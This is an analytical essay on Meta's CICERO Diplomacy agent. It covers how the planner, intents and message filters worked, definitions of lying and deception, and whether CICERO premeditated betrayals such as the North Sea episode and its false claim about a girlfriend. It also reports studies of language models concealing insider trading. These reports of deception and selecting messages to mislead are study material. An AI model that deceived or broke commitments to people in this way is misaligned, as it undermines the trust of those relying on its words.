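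This produced six separate predictions, but other players might be coordinating in conversations that CICERO could not see. To allow for this, CICERO sampled 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders. It gave more weight to combinations that made sense as coordinated play, such as one player supporting another's move. It then chose its own orders *a* to maximise

*u*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*),

this time with λ = 0.003. If the retreat and attack from the earlier example were CICERO's own options, retreat would score about 0.149 and attack about 0.175, so it would attack. The anchor policy would change the choice only if attack's advantage were less than about 0.004, which is under half a percentage point of expected score.

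This calculation also determined how much weight CICERO gave to its own promises. The anchor policy depended on CICERO's messages, so a promise to retreat made retreat more probable under τ. With such a small λ, this effect seldom outweighed a clear advantage, but Brown and colleagues say that it led CICERO to prefer orders consistent with its conversations when several options had similar values.

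CICERO used piKL to judge whether other players would gain by doing something other than what they had said. It had no separate test for lying. Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a position in which CICERO, playing France, proposes ending a fight with England, and they compare three possible replies. If England agrees to leave the English Channel provided CICERO's fleet also withdraws, CICERO predicts an 85 percent chance that England will retreat. It pulls back its fleet and begins moving armies away from the coast. If England replies angrily that it can't trust CICERO, CICERO predicts about a 90 percent chance that England will attack, and it attacks Edinburgh. If England agrees only on the condition that CICERO also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland, CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place because moving them would leave it too vulnerable.

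### Choosing an intent

Once CICERO had a plan, it built an intent for the player it was about to write to. For CICERO's own current turn, the intent contained the single set of orders that it planned to play. The team could have let the planner choose a more useful false plan to talk about, but used the real one to maximise honesty and make coordination easier. This meant that CICERO might reveal an attack to its target. People rarely announce attacks, so the language model also had few human messages to imitate when given such an intent.

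For the recipient's part, CICERO looked for orders that were at least a tenth as probable as the most likely option, both in its piKL prediction and in a model of what humans would talk about at that point. Among the orders that passed both tests, it chose those that gave it the highest expected score, assuming it carried out its own plan. If no orders passed both, it used the most likely ones from the model of human conversation.

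Suppose that in the earlier dispute over Burgundy, CICERO is Germany, plans to move from Munich to Burgundy, and is writing to Italy. Both models give the same probabilities for Italy's orders. Italy has a 60 percent chance of holding in Piedmont, which would give CICERO an expected score of 0.14, and a 10 percent chance of attacking Marseilles, which would give it 0.20. A third option, which would leave Italy's own centres undefended, has a 2 percent chance and would give CICERO 0.25. The threshold is a tenth of 60 percent, or 6 percent, which rules out the third option. Attacking Marseilles has the higher score of the two that remain, so CICERO uses it as Italy's part of the intent when it writes the message.

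The recipient might benefit from this choice too. Some of the player types in piKL choose mainly by value, so orders that were good for the recipient received extra probability. But CICERO chose among the plausible options only by its own score. When ClayStep assumed that the language model was finding good moves to suggest to people, MetaAI_Official replied that the planner found the moves and passed them to the language model through the intent. CICERO also considered moves that other players suggested, even unexpected ones, and played them if they were good.

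The model that imitated human conversations generated the orders for future turns, based on the intended orders for the current turn. The planner did not choose them, partly to save time and partly because the future board was uncertain. When CICERO offered to help someone next year, the offer reflected what a human might plausibly say at that point rather than a calculation by the planner.

Changing the intent changed the messages. In one test position where CICERO played England, an intent to land an army in Belgium produced this message to France: "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" An intent to help France take Belgium produced an offer of support instead. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO had limited control over explanations, questions and the strategic release of information because the intent contained only orders. In the terms used earlier, the planner sent the language model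 instructions through a closed channel, and the language model turned them into text for an open one. The planner selected which moves to request, but the reasons, tone and small talk came from the language model's imitation of people.

### Filtering the messages

Even when given an intent to follow, the language model often made mistakes. It described moves that had never happened, miscounted units and contradicted itself, so CICERO checked each candidate message with several filters.

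CICERO used sixteen classifiers to screen its messages for nonsense. The team trained them to distinguish real messages from versions with deliberate errors, such as Picardy in place of Paris, and from the output of weaker language models. Some focused on numbers, negations or explanations, where the language model was especially unreliable. If any classifier's score passed its threshold, CICERO rejected the message. The combined filter caught 83 percent of the nonsense in a small evaluation set. In tournament games, it rejected 53 percent of the messages the model produced.

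Another filter tested whether a message matched the intent behind it. CICERO estimated how probable its planned orders would appear before and after sending the message, and rejected the message if the probability fell by more than a small amount. Experts had marked 20 of 1,013 test messages as contradicting the plan. The filter caught 13 of these, or 65 percent, but also rejected 24 percent of the others. The 65 percent figure is only a rough estimate because the test included so few contradictions. The filter checked only orders for the current turn, so it could not test promises about later turns.

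The value filter screened messages by their likely effect on CICERO's prospects. For each of eight candidates, CICERO predicted how the recipient would play after reading it and calculated the expected score of its own planned orders. If the best and worst candidates differed by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of 1.1, CICERO dropped the worst three and chose at random from the other five. The team set these thresholds so that the filter would apply in about 15 percent of cases. When experts had a preference between an accepted message and a rejected one, they chose the accepted message 62 percent of the time.

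Together, the two filters could block both the truth and a lie about the same plan. Suppose CICERO plans to enter Burgundy and is writing to France. "I'm going for Burgundy" is true, but it might lead France to defend the province, so the value filter may remove it. "I'll stay out of Burgundy" contradicts the plan, so the intent filter should remove it. A message about Belgium could pass both. If the filters had worked perfectly, CICERO could have kept quiet about an attack but could not have denied it. But the intent filter missed about a third of the contradictions in its test, and CICERO could still change its plan after sending an accurate message.

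Other filters removed insults, repeated messages, web links, email addresses and common names. CICERO also had a list of about 100 blocked words and phrases, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet". The language model tended to generate false details about its personal life, earlier games or problems with the website, because people often mentioned such things in the training data. The list caught ten messages in a sample of 1,330 raw messages.

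The list of a hundred blocked phrases, which the team created to prevent invented statements, was the nearest thing CICERO had to a limit on the subjects it could discuss. According to Meta's project page, CICERO could chat casually about almost anything a human player might discuss. Free text remains an open channel even with those phrases blocked, because the same subject can come up in other words.

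Some errors passed every filter. In a test game, CICERO, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice. Later in the conversation, CICERO said it was "not a fan of the move to Venice". Italy, played by one of the paper's authors, pointed out that CICERO had suggested the move.

### When to write, and to whom

A separate model, trained on the timing of human messages, decided whether CICERO should write to a player. Imitating the average player would have made CICERO too quiet, since the top 5 percent of players sent almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average. The team therefore added two rules. During the first two years of a game, CICERO tried to start each turn with a message to every player. After that, it tried to write to any player with whom its initial intent involved support, a convoy or a joint attack. This rule applied to at least one player on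 65.5 percent of later turns.

In simulated games, CICERO's score could depend heavily on how many messages it sent. Against six agents that imitated humans, it averaged 13.7 percent when it sent no messages, 32.0 percent in its standard version, and 50.4 percent when it sent about four times as many messages as the standard version. The content seemed to matter less, since removing the intents and all the filters from the standard version did not lower its score. Brown and colleagues explain that friendly players in the training data send many messages, so the imitating agents treated frequent messages as a sign of friendship. Against six copies of CICERO, the version that sent more messages averaged 15.7 percent, close to the 14.3 percent baseline. Wongkamjan and colleagues later found that messages had little effect in games between copies of CICERO as well. These results reveal a weakness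 in imitating agents, but they cannot show how people respond to frequent messages.

Negotiations in CICERO's league games lasted five minutes per turn, and writing one message took 10 to 30 seconds. The team therefore gave each of the six conversations its own machine and used another to update CICERO's orders. A new message from France, for example, interrupted only the conversation with France, so a message to Italy could go out before CICERO had taken account of what France had written.

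At the end of each turn, CICERO submitted its most recent plan, even if it had described an earlier one to another player. Sources disagree about whether its broken promises were therefore lies. MetaAI_Official said that CICERO might change its mind but did not intentionally lie, while *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, accuses it of "premeditated deception".

### Where the pressure to influence people came from

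Three features of CICERO's design favoured messages that influenced people in useful ways: the choice of the recipient's orders, the value filter and the rules about whom to contact. All three operated during play, not during the training of CICERO's main parts.

| Part of CICERO | What it learned from | Did it read messages? | Did it learn by playing for a higher score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Human messages labelled with intents | Yes | No |
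| Anchor policy | Human orders and conversations | Yes | No |
| Model of human intents | Labels on human messages | Yes | No |
| Nonsense classifiers | Real and corrupted messages | Yes | No |
| Message timing model | When people wrote to each other | Yes | No |
| Value function and fast policy | Self-play that began from human games | No | Yes |

None of these parts both read messages and learned by playing for a higher score. Reinforcement learning used games without dialogue because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. The self-play agents stayed close to a prediction of all seven players' orders in human games. Those orders reflected private agreements, so the agents could learn the value of coordination without exchanging messages.

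CICERO therefore could not learn by trial and error that flattery, guilt or a false story won games. It could still use such methods if they appeared in the human messages it had learned from, and imitating highly rated players may have given it some of their persuasive habits. During play, the value filter could also favour a manipulative message over a neutral one if the model predicted that the message would usefully change the recipient's orders. But the filter could only remove candidates that the language model had already written, and it never searched for the most effective wording.

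CICERO also looked only a short way ahead when it planned its conversations. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, it reasoned about messages only through their effect on orders for the current turn, and did not model how a conversation might change a relationship over several turns. The planner could therefore ask for help that was useful now, but it could not calculate that helping a player this year would make betraying them more profitable two years later. Its orders did take the rest of the game into account, because its value function estimated final scores. Meta's announcement credits CICERO with longer-range planning in its conversations, saying that it could foresee needing a particular player's support later in the game and "craft a strategy to win that person's favor".

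### Forty games against people

CICERO played 40 anonymous games in a webDiplomacy league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Meta did not tell its human opponents which player was a program. The games used a "blitz" format, with short negotiations and a fixed end after the game year 1908. CICERO sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play, or about 132 per game.

CICERO's average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 opponents. Its high score pulled the human average down, so the 14.3 percent baseline is a fairer comparison. CICERO scored about 1.8 times that baseline. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. It came tenth among all 83 players, but six of the nine above it had played only once. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants within the league.

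These results show that CICERO was a strong player in fast games, but not how much its messages contributed. Its planner came from no-press agents that were already very strong, and the team did not enter a silent version in the league for comparison. Later tests against people addressed this question more directly.

The league records contain some evidence that talking improved coordination. Brown and colleagues counted how often one player supported another's move and the other player made that move. CICERO gave or received this kind of support 2.60 times per game. When they substituted the orders CICERO would have chosen at the start of each turn, before any messages, the figure fell to 2.08. Orders from a no-press version of Diplodocus produced 1.58, while the human players in the same games averaged 3.51.

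Conversation therefore helped CICERO coordinate its orders with other players, though people still coordinated more with each other. The comparison does not show who influenced whom. CICERO may have persuaded another player to support its move, or changed its own orders to fit what that player had already decided.

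## Lies, broken promises and changed plans: what counts as deception by a program

When CICERO told a player one thing and ordered another, its developers said it had changed its mind and its critics said it had lied. The orders would be the same in either case, so they can't show which side is right. Suppose France, with a fleet in Brest, writes to England, "I'll stay out of the Channel", and then moves the fleet there. England can see that the statement turned out false, but not whether France planned the move before writing, decided on it afterwards, or had no plan at all.

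### One move, several descriptions

| What France does | What to call it |
|---|---|
| Plans to enter the Channel and writes "I'll stay out", wanting England to believe it | A lie |
| Writes "I'll stay out", then orders the fleet in, for whatever reason | A broken commitment |
| Plans to enter and does not mention the Channel | Withholding |
| Plans to enter and writes "I still need Portugal", which is true, so that England will think the fleet is going south | Misleading with a true statement |
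| Is too weak to fight, but threatens war if England enters the Channel | A bluff |
| Plans to stay out and says so, then decides to enter and keeps quiet | A silent change of plan |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement the speaker thinks is false, made to someone the speaker wants to believe it. Because this depends only on what the speaker thinks and wants, a lie can be true by accident. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner who thinks his comrade is hiding elsewhere tells his captors that the man is in the cemetery, and they find him there. A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but deceiving someone means they end up with a false belief.

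A lie does not always lead to a broken commitment. Suppose France plans to enter the Channel but says it will stay out. If Italy then attacks France, and France stays out because of the attack, France has lied but kept its word. Comparing messages with orders therefore counts broken commitments, which include honest changes of mind and exclude lies like this one.

Withholding information is harder to classify. In a 1977 article quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count it as deception to keep someone from learning a truth or to let a false belief stand. They also allow for unintentional deception. Critics reply that being ignorant is different from being mistaken, as not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. The critics seem right about Diplomacy, since players write their orders in secret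 and everyone withholds most of their plans. But their objection applies only when the listener has no false belief. If something France wrote last week led England to think the Channel is safe, France's silence leaves England mistaken as well as ignorant.

The economist Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines lying and deception differently. A lie is a message whose accepted meaning conflicts with what the speaker believes, whatever the speaker intends. A message is deceptive if the speaker could have sent another that would have left the listener closer to the truth. Telling only part of the truth is therefore deceptive if the listener would have believed all of it. By that standard, nearly every Diplomacy player deceives someone on nearly every turn.

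### Functional and intention-based definitions

Most of these definitions mention beliefs and intentions, and philosophers disagree about whether programs have any. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues avoid the problem with a functional definition, based on the effects of a system's behaviour. Under this definition, a system deceives if it regularly produces false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than truth, such as winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating human text. An occasional accidental falsehood does not count.

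In an appendix, Park and colleagues argue that this definition holds up under most views of machine minds. They favour functionalism, which identifies a belief or goal by the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. On one version, a system has a goal if it is disposed to act in ways that would achieve that goal if its beliefs were true, and some programs may qualify. Stricter versions also require particular kinds of internal representation, which programs may lack. Other writers think that language models only play roles, or only predict words without understanding them. Park and colleagues answer that one can still ask whether the roles or predictions leave people with false beliefs. A later survey, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), also sets intent aside but adds the condition that the listener must act on the false belief in a way that benefits the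 system.

Functional definitions suit a regulator who wants to know whether a system misleads people, but they explain little about why it does so. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time the system trades and hides the fact, though it did not choose concealment for its effect on anyone. Park and colleagues could reply that their definition also excludes this system, because the coin flips are not aimed at any outcome. To apply the definition to a real program, however, an observer has to work out which falsehoods serve the program's objective and which are incidental to it, and the definition gives no method for this.

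An intention-based definition requires the system to have chosen its message for the effect on the listener. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, set out a version that Ward had developed with other colleagues. It defines each mental term by what an agent does or would do:

- An agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the opposite.
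- An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one course over another. If the outcome were going to happen anyway, the agent would be willing to switch.
- One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other's decision, and the other holds a false belief that the first does not share.

Their example is a small war game. A commander, who is strong 90% of the time, either defends or retreats. An enemy sees this choice but not the commander's strength, and attacks only if the commander retreats. The commander gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for choosing the action that suits its strength, which for a weak commander is retreating. A weak commander therefore gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating. If the enemy never attacked, a weak commander would get 3 points for retreating and still only 2 for defending, so it would retreat. It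 therefore defends in order to prevent an attack. The enemy wrongly believes the commander is strong, while the commander knows it is weak, so all the conditions for deception hold.

This definition doesn't require access to a program's internal workings either, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls it functional for that reason. Applying Park and colleagues' definition requires a record of many messages and what people believed after reading them, while applying the intention-based one requires knowing what the program would have done if the listener's response had not depended on the message.

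Shkolnikov had two language models play a trader who had used a secret tip and then had to report to a manager. One model's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not already know about it than when the manager did, and the other's was 13 points higher. So the models' answers depended partly on whether there was anyone to mislead. They also depended heavily on the wording of the question, and the differences were only 8 points and 1 point when the questions were phrased negatively.

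### What premeditation adds

Premeditated deception is a more serious charge. It requires that the speaker had a conflicting plan before giving an assurance, still held that plan when giving it, and gave the assurance because of the plan. The first condition fails if France promises to stay out of the Channel and only later decides to enter. The second fails if France plans to enter, drops the plan, sincerely promises to stay out, and then returns to the plan. The third fails if France reassures every neighbour at the start of every turn, whatever it plans to do. Its promise to England may then be a lie, but the plan to enter the Channel is not the reason France made it.

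The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention helps explain why the plan has to last. Bratman treats an intention as a commitment that shapes later decisions and that a person does not reconsider without some reason. Someone who intends to take the Channel rules out conflicting options and starts looking for ways to take it. One way is to keep England's fleet away, which a false promise may achieve.

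CICERO's plans were commitments only in a weak sense, because it replanned after every message and gave little weight to what it had already said. A plan to attack could still last through a whole turn if each recalculation gave the same result. That would meet the first two conditions, but a critic would also have to show that the plan produced the assurance.

A program's later account of its plans is poor evidence of what it planned. Shkolnikov asked the two models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so no run could contain a choice of its own. Yet when asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. When the instructions had named a secret choice beforehand, the models gave that option about 99.9 percent of the probability. They could report a choice recorded in their text,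 but they also reported choices they had never made. CICERO's plans are easier to study because its planner produced a definite set of orders before the language model wrote anything.

Park and colleagues say that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and must then be kept. They use the phrase "premeditated deception" for a promise that, in their reading of the game records, CICERO never intended to keep. Their definition of deception cannot support this claim, because a program could produce the same pattern of false beliefs by changing its plans late in the turn. Showing premeditation requires evidence of what CICERO was planning when it wrote the promise.

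### Four hard cases

*A poker bluff.* A player with a weak hand bets high, and the opponent folds. A bet is not a statement, so the player has not lied. But the player bets high because of what the opponent will conclude, which meets the intention-based definition. Suppose the player has a strong hand half the time, always bets high with one, and also bets high with a third of weak hands. Three-quarters of the high bets then come from strong hands. An opponent who knows this will put the chance of a weak hand at 25 percent after a high bet, which is right on average. Sobel still counts the bluff as deceptive, because a low bet would have revealed the weak hand for certain. In his formal definition, a message is deceptive if the beliefs it produces are a mixture

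*b*(high bet) = *p* × *b*(low bet) + (1 − *p*) × *r*,

where *b* is what the opponent believes after each bet, *r* is a belief that gives the truth no chance at all, and *p* is less than 1. Here *p* is one quarter and *r* is certainty that the hand is strong.

A forum post, *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, asks whether a false signal is still deceptive once everyone has allowed for it. A bluff is still deceptive when the opponent knows how often the player bluffs but not whether a particular bet is a bluff. Diplomacy players are in a similar position when they know that people lie but cannot tell which messages are lies.

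A program may make a promise and then change its plan ten seconds later. The promise was not a lie, because it matched the plan when it was made, but the partner is still relying on it and there may be time to send a correction. For Chisholm and Feehan, leaving the partner with the false belief would be deception by omission. CICERO's design made corrections less likely, because the value filter could remove a warning that would have hurt CICERO's position.

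The functional definition is stricter with such a program. If the program regularly makes promises, breaks them when it finds a better option and profits from its partners' trust, it counts as deceptive even if every promise was accurate when sent. Kramár and colleagues' Simple Deviator is an extreme example, since it constantly misled its partners but never agreed to a contract in order to mislead them.

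A message can be true and still be selected because it leaves the hearer exposed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman's boyfriend asks if she has seen her former partner this week. She truthfully answers that the man has been ill for a fortnight, but she saw him last night. CICERO would be doing something similar if it planned to attack Burgundy and wrote to France only about Belgium. The value filter could favour such a message, but only because of how France was likely to respond. If France's orders were already fixed, every candidate message would have had the same value, and the filter would have had no basis for rejecting any of them. The filter therefore selected messages for their effect on France's decision, even though the language model that wrote them had no such aim.

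This meets the first part of the intention-based definition. The rest requires France to act as it would if it knew that Burgundy was safe. If the message only changes the subject and France remains unsure, France has not been deceived. The selection was also loose, since the filter removed only the worst candidates. Still, this may be where CICERO came closest to intentional deception, and a search for false statements would miss it.

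Strong players often write "I never stab an ally", and a language model trained on their messages may copy it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect's camouflage is passive deception. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, may show only conditioned deception, because it has learned that whining opens the door. Tactical deception means acting because of the effect on another's mind, as a poker player does when bluffing. To tell conditioned from tactical deception, one could watch what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining regardless, conditioning is the more likely explanation. The equivalent test for a language model is whether its reassurances change with what the reader already knows.

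Shkolnikov compares such a model to a person reading a misleading script aloud. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. After a ten-minute breakdown, CICERO claimed it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie, though the simplest explanation seems to be that the model was imitating text. Under their definition, the source of the words doesn't matter, because a model that imitates text is pursuing an outcome other than truth.

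General-purpose language models raise a further difficulty, because people can tell them to play a character who lies. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model playing such a character is trying to mislead anyone or just following instructions.

### Whether a permitted lie wrongs anyone

The rules of Diplomacy let players say whatever they like, so one could conclude that nothing they say to each other is a lie. Pruss (2025), in *A curious poker variant*, takes this view of the party game Mafia, in which false statements are part of the game, and compares its players to actors. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that nobody can lie to a person who has expressly agreed to hear untruths. The philosopher Thomas Carson has argued that two hardened negotiators who misstate their final prices do not lie, because neither vouches for the figure and both know it.

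The idea that permission to lie changes what words mean fits Diplomacy poorly. Pruss imagines a form of poker in which players may say false things only when they hold a joker, so "I have two aces" amounts to "I have two aces or I have a joker", which still tells the listener something. Diplomacy players may lie at any time. If that permission changed the meaning of words in the same way, every promise would amount to "I will do this, or the rules allow me to lie", which is always true and so tells the listener nothing. But players do rely on each other's promises, and Paquette and colleagues' figures on support orders suggest that private messages help them coordinate. A false promise works in Diplomacy because the listener takes it, at least partly, as a promise. It is therefore a real lie, and whether it wrongs anyone depends on what the players have accepted.

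Some followers of Kant argue that nobody can consent to a lie, because valid consent requires knowing what one is agreeing to, and a false statement can't deceive someone who knows it is false. Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, replies that a person can agree to hear one lie in the next five minutes without knowing which statement it will be. He points to Liar, Liar, a parlour game in which players score by telling successful lies about their own lives. Anyone who joins and later complains about a lie has misunderstood the game.

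Strudler doubts, however, that consent explains most acceptable lies. He imagines a man, Paolo, who joins a poker game after announcing that he does not consent to lies. The others laugh and deal him in. Strudler argues that Paolo, though he has not consented, has assumed the risk of being lied to, because he entered the game knowingly and voluntarily and it would be unfair to make everyone else change how they play for his sake. Assumption of risk describes many Diplomacy players better than consent does, since they would much rather have an honest ally but play knowing that they may not get one.

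Others are less permissive. Sherwood (2021), in *A Lie Is a Lie*, argues that lying in business negotiations is no less wrong than lying elsewhere and rejects the appeal to consent. *Deceit Games*, a Face to Face Games column that discusses Diplomacy, objects to outright lies even in play. If everyone knows the rules, that seems too strict for a game whose rulebook includes a lie among its examples. *The Moral Poker Face* argues that the case for bluffing in games does not extend to everyday life, because people outside a game do not know to expect it.

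People who agree to play a game accept only some of the risks. As Strudler points out, someone who asks a friend for a lift has not agreed to let him drive drunk. Diplomacy players accept that others may lie about orders, alliances and what a third player said. CICERO's opponents accepted this too, though Meta had not told them which player was a program. Not knowing this makes little difference to promises about the board, since a human opponent could have broken the same promises and they were free to lie to CICERO in return. It matters more when the program makes claims about its own life, such as saying it has a girlfriend, because players who expect rivals to bluff about their moves have not obviously agreed to confide in a machine.

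The same limit applies to promises about things outside the game. Suppose Germany offers to read Italy's thesis in exchange for an attack on Marseilles, but does not intend to read it. The person playing Italy knew that Germany might lie about its armies, but had no reason to expect that a false promise about the thesis would be acceptable as part of the game.

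## Did CICERO plan its deceptions in advance?

Meta presented CICERO as an honest player in a game where players often lie. In 2023, *AI Deception* called it "an expert liar" and said it had planned to betray a player before winning that player's trust. The two sides largely agree on what CICERO wrote but disagree about what it was planning at the time, which the messages alone cannot show.

### What Meta's team claimed

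The most careful claim comes from the CICERO paper, in which Bakhtin and colleagues write that they used the planner to control CICERO's dialogue so that it would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They also concede that CICERO occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

Mike Lewis, one of the paper's co-authors, went further in public remarks quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, an essay that appeared on the forum LessWrong a month after Meta's announcement. He wrote that the team had designed CICERO "to never intentionally backstab" and that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take", although its plans sometimes changed. The second claim can't be true of every message if the paper's concession is true.

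Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion, worked on CICERO. In the team's online question session in December 2022, he wrote through the MetaAI_Official account that CICERO only ever "lied" by accident, and that "you could see when it sent messages it meant them". This suggests the team could look at CICERO's plans alongside its messages, at least in some games.

Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* dropped the qualifications from the claim and stated that CICERO does not lie. Goff's comments in the article were more guarded. He said that CICERO performed better when it didn't lie, even when it openly told a player that it was attacking them, and that it would usually give an honest answer to a direct question. He also said that CICERO had learned on its own not to volunteer information. This doesn't fit the design very well, since the developers built the value filter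 partly to stop CICERO from leaking information, and no part of CICERO learned from the results of its own messages.

Adam Lerer, another member of the team, gave a practical reason for the policy. In a remark that *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* also quotes, he said the team had "abandoned" deception partly because CICERO was bad at judging how much a lie would hurt it later. The essay raises the possibility that the team first tried to build a deceptive version. Either way, by Lerer's explanation, honesty was at least partly a way to get better results from a planner that could not plan far ahead.

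Lewis, Lerer and the MetaAI_Official account made these remarks in 2022, before the accusations in *AI Deception*. The remarks answer the general charge that CICERO lied, but they were not responses to any of the episodes below.

### Four episodes from the games

Park and colleagues searched the records of CICERO's games and say they found many examples of deception that the CICERO paper had not reported, four of which they describe.

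The most serious case concerns the North Sea, which borders England's east coast. CICERO, playing France, discussed with Germany which of them should move there, and they agreed on an invasion. CICERO then told England that it would defend it if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England seemed convinced, CICERO told Germany to go ahead, adding that England thought France was supporting him.

In another exchange, also as France, CICERO agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area both would keep their units out of. It soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England.

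CICERO, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. The person playing Russia asked why, and remarked that Austria was now obviously a threat to everyone. CICERO replied, "To be honest, I thought you would take the guaranteed gains in Turkey," and added that it had expected Russia to stab Austria afterward.

In the last episode, CICERO broke down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this excuse may have helped CICERO by making it seem like a trustworthy human player.

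*AI Deception* describes only the North Sea episode as premeditated. It presents the demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia as betrayals, in which CICERO made an agreement and later broke it, and the phone message as a bald-faced lie.

### The argument for premeditation

The argument about the North Sea can be set out in three steps:

1. CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea before it offered to defend England there.
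2. The offer to England contradicted the agreement with Germany.
3. Someone who changes their mind makes a promise first and forms the conflicting plan afterwards. Here the conflicting plan came first.

Park and colleagues conclude that a change of mind cannot explain the episode, because CICERO planned with Germany to betray England before allying with England. Most Diplomacy players would draw the same conclusion if a person had sent these messages.

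The weak point in the argument is that it infers CICERO's plans from its messages. The transcript shows that CICERO wrote to Germany about an invasion before it wrote to England about defence. Anyone who concludes from this that CICERO was already planning the invasion must assume that its message to Germany was honest, while holding that its message to England was not. CICERO could have been misleading Germany, or its messages to both countries could have been unreliable evidence of its plans. Its later message to Germany makes England the likelier victim, but CICERO sent it after reassuring England, so it cannot show what CICERO was planning when it gave that reassurance. CICERO's final orders would have the same limitation.

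The third step also does not rule out that CICERO changed its plan twice. It could have planned an attack, dropped it, made England a sincere offer, and then returned to the attack. This would be strange behavior in a person, and few would believe it as an excuse, but it is less strange in a program that recalculated its plan during the conversation and gave its earlier promises very little weight.

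### How every message could have been sincere

The best defence of CICERO is that its planner kept only one plan at a time, which it passed to the language model and recalculated as new messages arrived.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how this could produce the North Sea episode without any message that was false when CICERO sent it. Suppose CICERO, as France, can either join an attack on the North Sea or help England defend it. Let *q* be the chance, as CICERO estimates it, that England will leave the North Sea open. The expected scores are

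attack: 0.12 + 0.10*q*

defend: 0.16,

so CICERO plans to attack whenever *q* is above 0.4.

| What has just happened | *q* | Value of attacking | Value of defending | CICERO's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO and Germany discuss an invasion | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.16 | Attack |
| England says it is worried about the North Sea | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.16 | Defend |
| CICERO offers help, and England says it will sail to Norway | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 | Attack |

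CICERO's offer of help matches its plan when it sends the offer. England believes the offer and moves its fleet away, which leaves the sea empty and makes an attack worthwhile again. The planner gave a small bonus to orders that fitted the conversation. But at CICERO's setting of λ = 0.003, the offer would have to make defending more than 600,000 times as probable as attacking to outweigh a 0.04 advantage for attacking.

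The order of the messages therefore doesn't prove premeditation. This defence is not very comforting, though, because England's trust causes the attack. A player who doubted CICERO and kept a fleet in the North Sea would have been safer.

The writer Gwern made a similar objection in a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*. He argued that honesty is "a system-level property, not a part-level property", so a program built from honest parts can still deceive people. He suggested that training might teach CICERO to prefer statements that later led to profitable betrayals. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* replies that the training did not involve the language model in this way. That reply seems right about the choice of statements, because the self-play games contained no messages. But the value function could still learn from those games that a position with an undefended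 neighbour is good, which is all the example above requires.

An agent that cannot send messages can still betray other players. The same essay quotes a strong player on Diplodocus, the no-press agent from which CICERO's planner developed. He had seen "player after player get decimated by this AI after aligning themselves with it", although Diplodocus could not send messages and so could not promise them anything. Some of the apparent treachery in CICERO's games may therefore come from a planner that reconsidered its alliances every turn, with the messages making each reversal look more personal.

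### How often CICERO really replanned

Lewis's account depends on CICERO having one current plan, which its messages reflected. The engineering was more complicated than that, and its details support both sides in some ways.

To save time in fast games, Bakhtin and colleagues had CICERO store an intent and reuse it when it sent several messages in a row without receiving a new one. When it replanned after sending a message that turn, it kept its earlier list of possible orders and added ten new samples for itself and for each player who had written since. An attack it had already considered would therefore usually stay on the list. This makes it more plausible that CICERO kept a plan to invade the North Sea between its conversation with Germany and its conversation with England.

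On the other hand, CICERO may have had several plans at once, because the separate machines that handled its six conversations worked independently. The planner also sampled possible orders at random, so two machines could choose different orders when the options had similar values. The machine writing to Germany could have been working from a plan to attack while the one writing to England was working from a plan to defend, with each sending messages that matched its own plan.

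If that happened, it makes little sense to ask what "CICERO" was planning at that moment. The promise to England would not be premeditated deception, because the machine that made it would have had no plan to break it. That would not excuse the result, since England would still have received a promise from a program that was arranging the opposite with Germany.

*AI Deception* says that CICERO planned "to build a fake alliance" so that its victim would be undefended. CICERO could not plan a relationship over several turns, so the claim is wrong if it means that CICERO planned to cultivate a friendship over several game years in order to exploit it. But the claim could also mean that CICERO planned within a single turn, for example by getting England to leave the North Sea so that an attack that same turn would succeed, and CICERO did calculate effects of this kind.

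### Text that strayed from the plan

A false assurance could also come from the language model, which sometimes wrote messages that contradicted its intent. The filter meant to catch these contradictions missed some of them.

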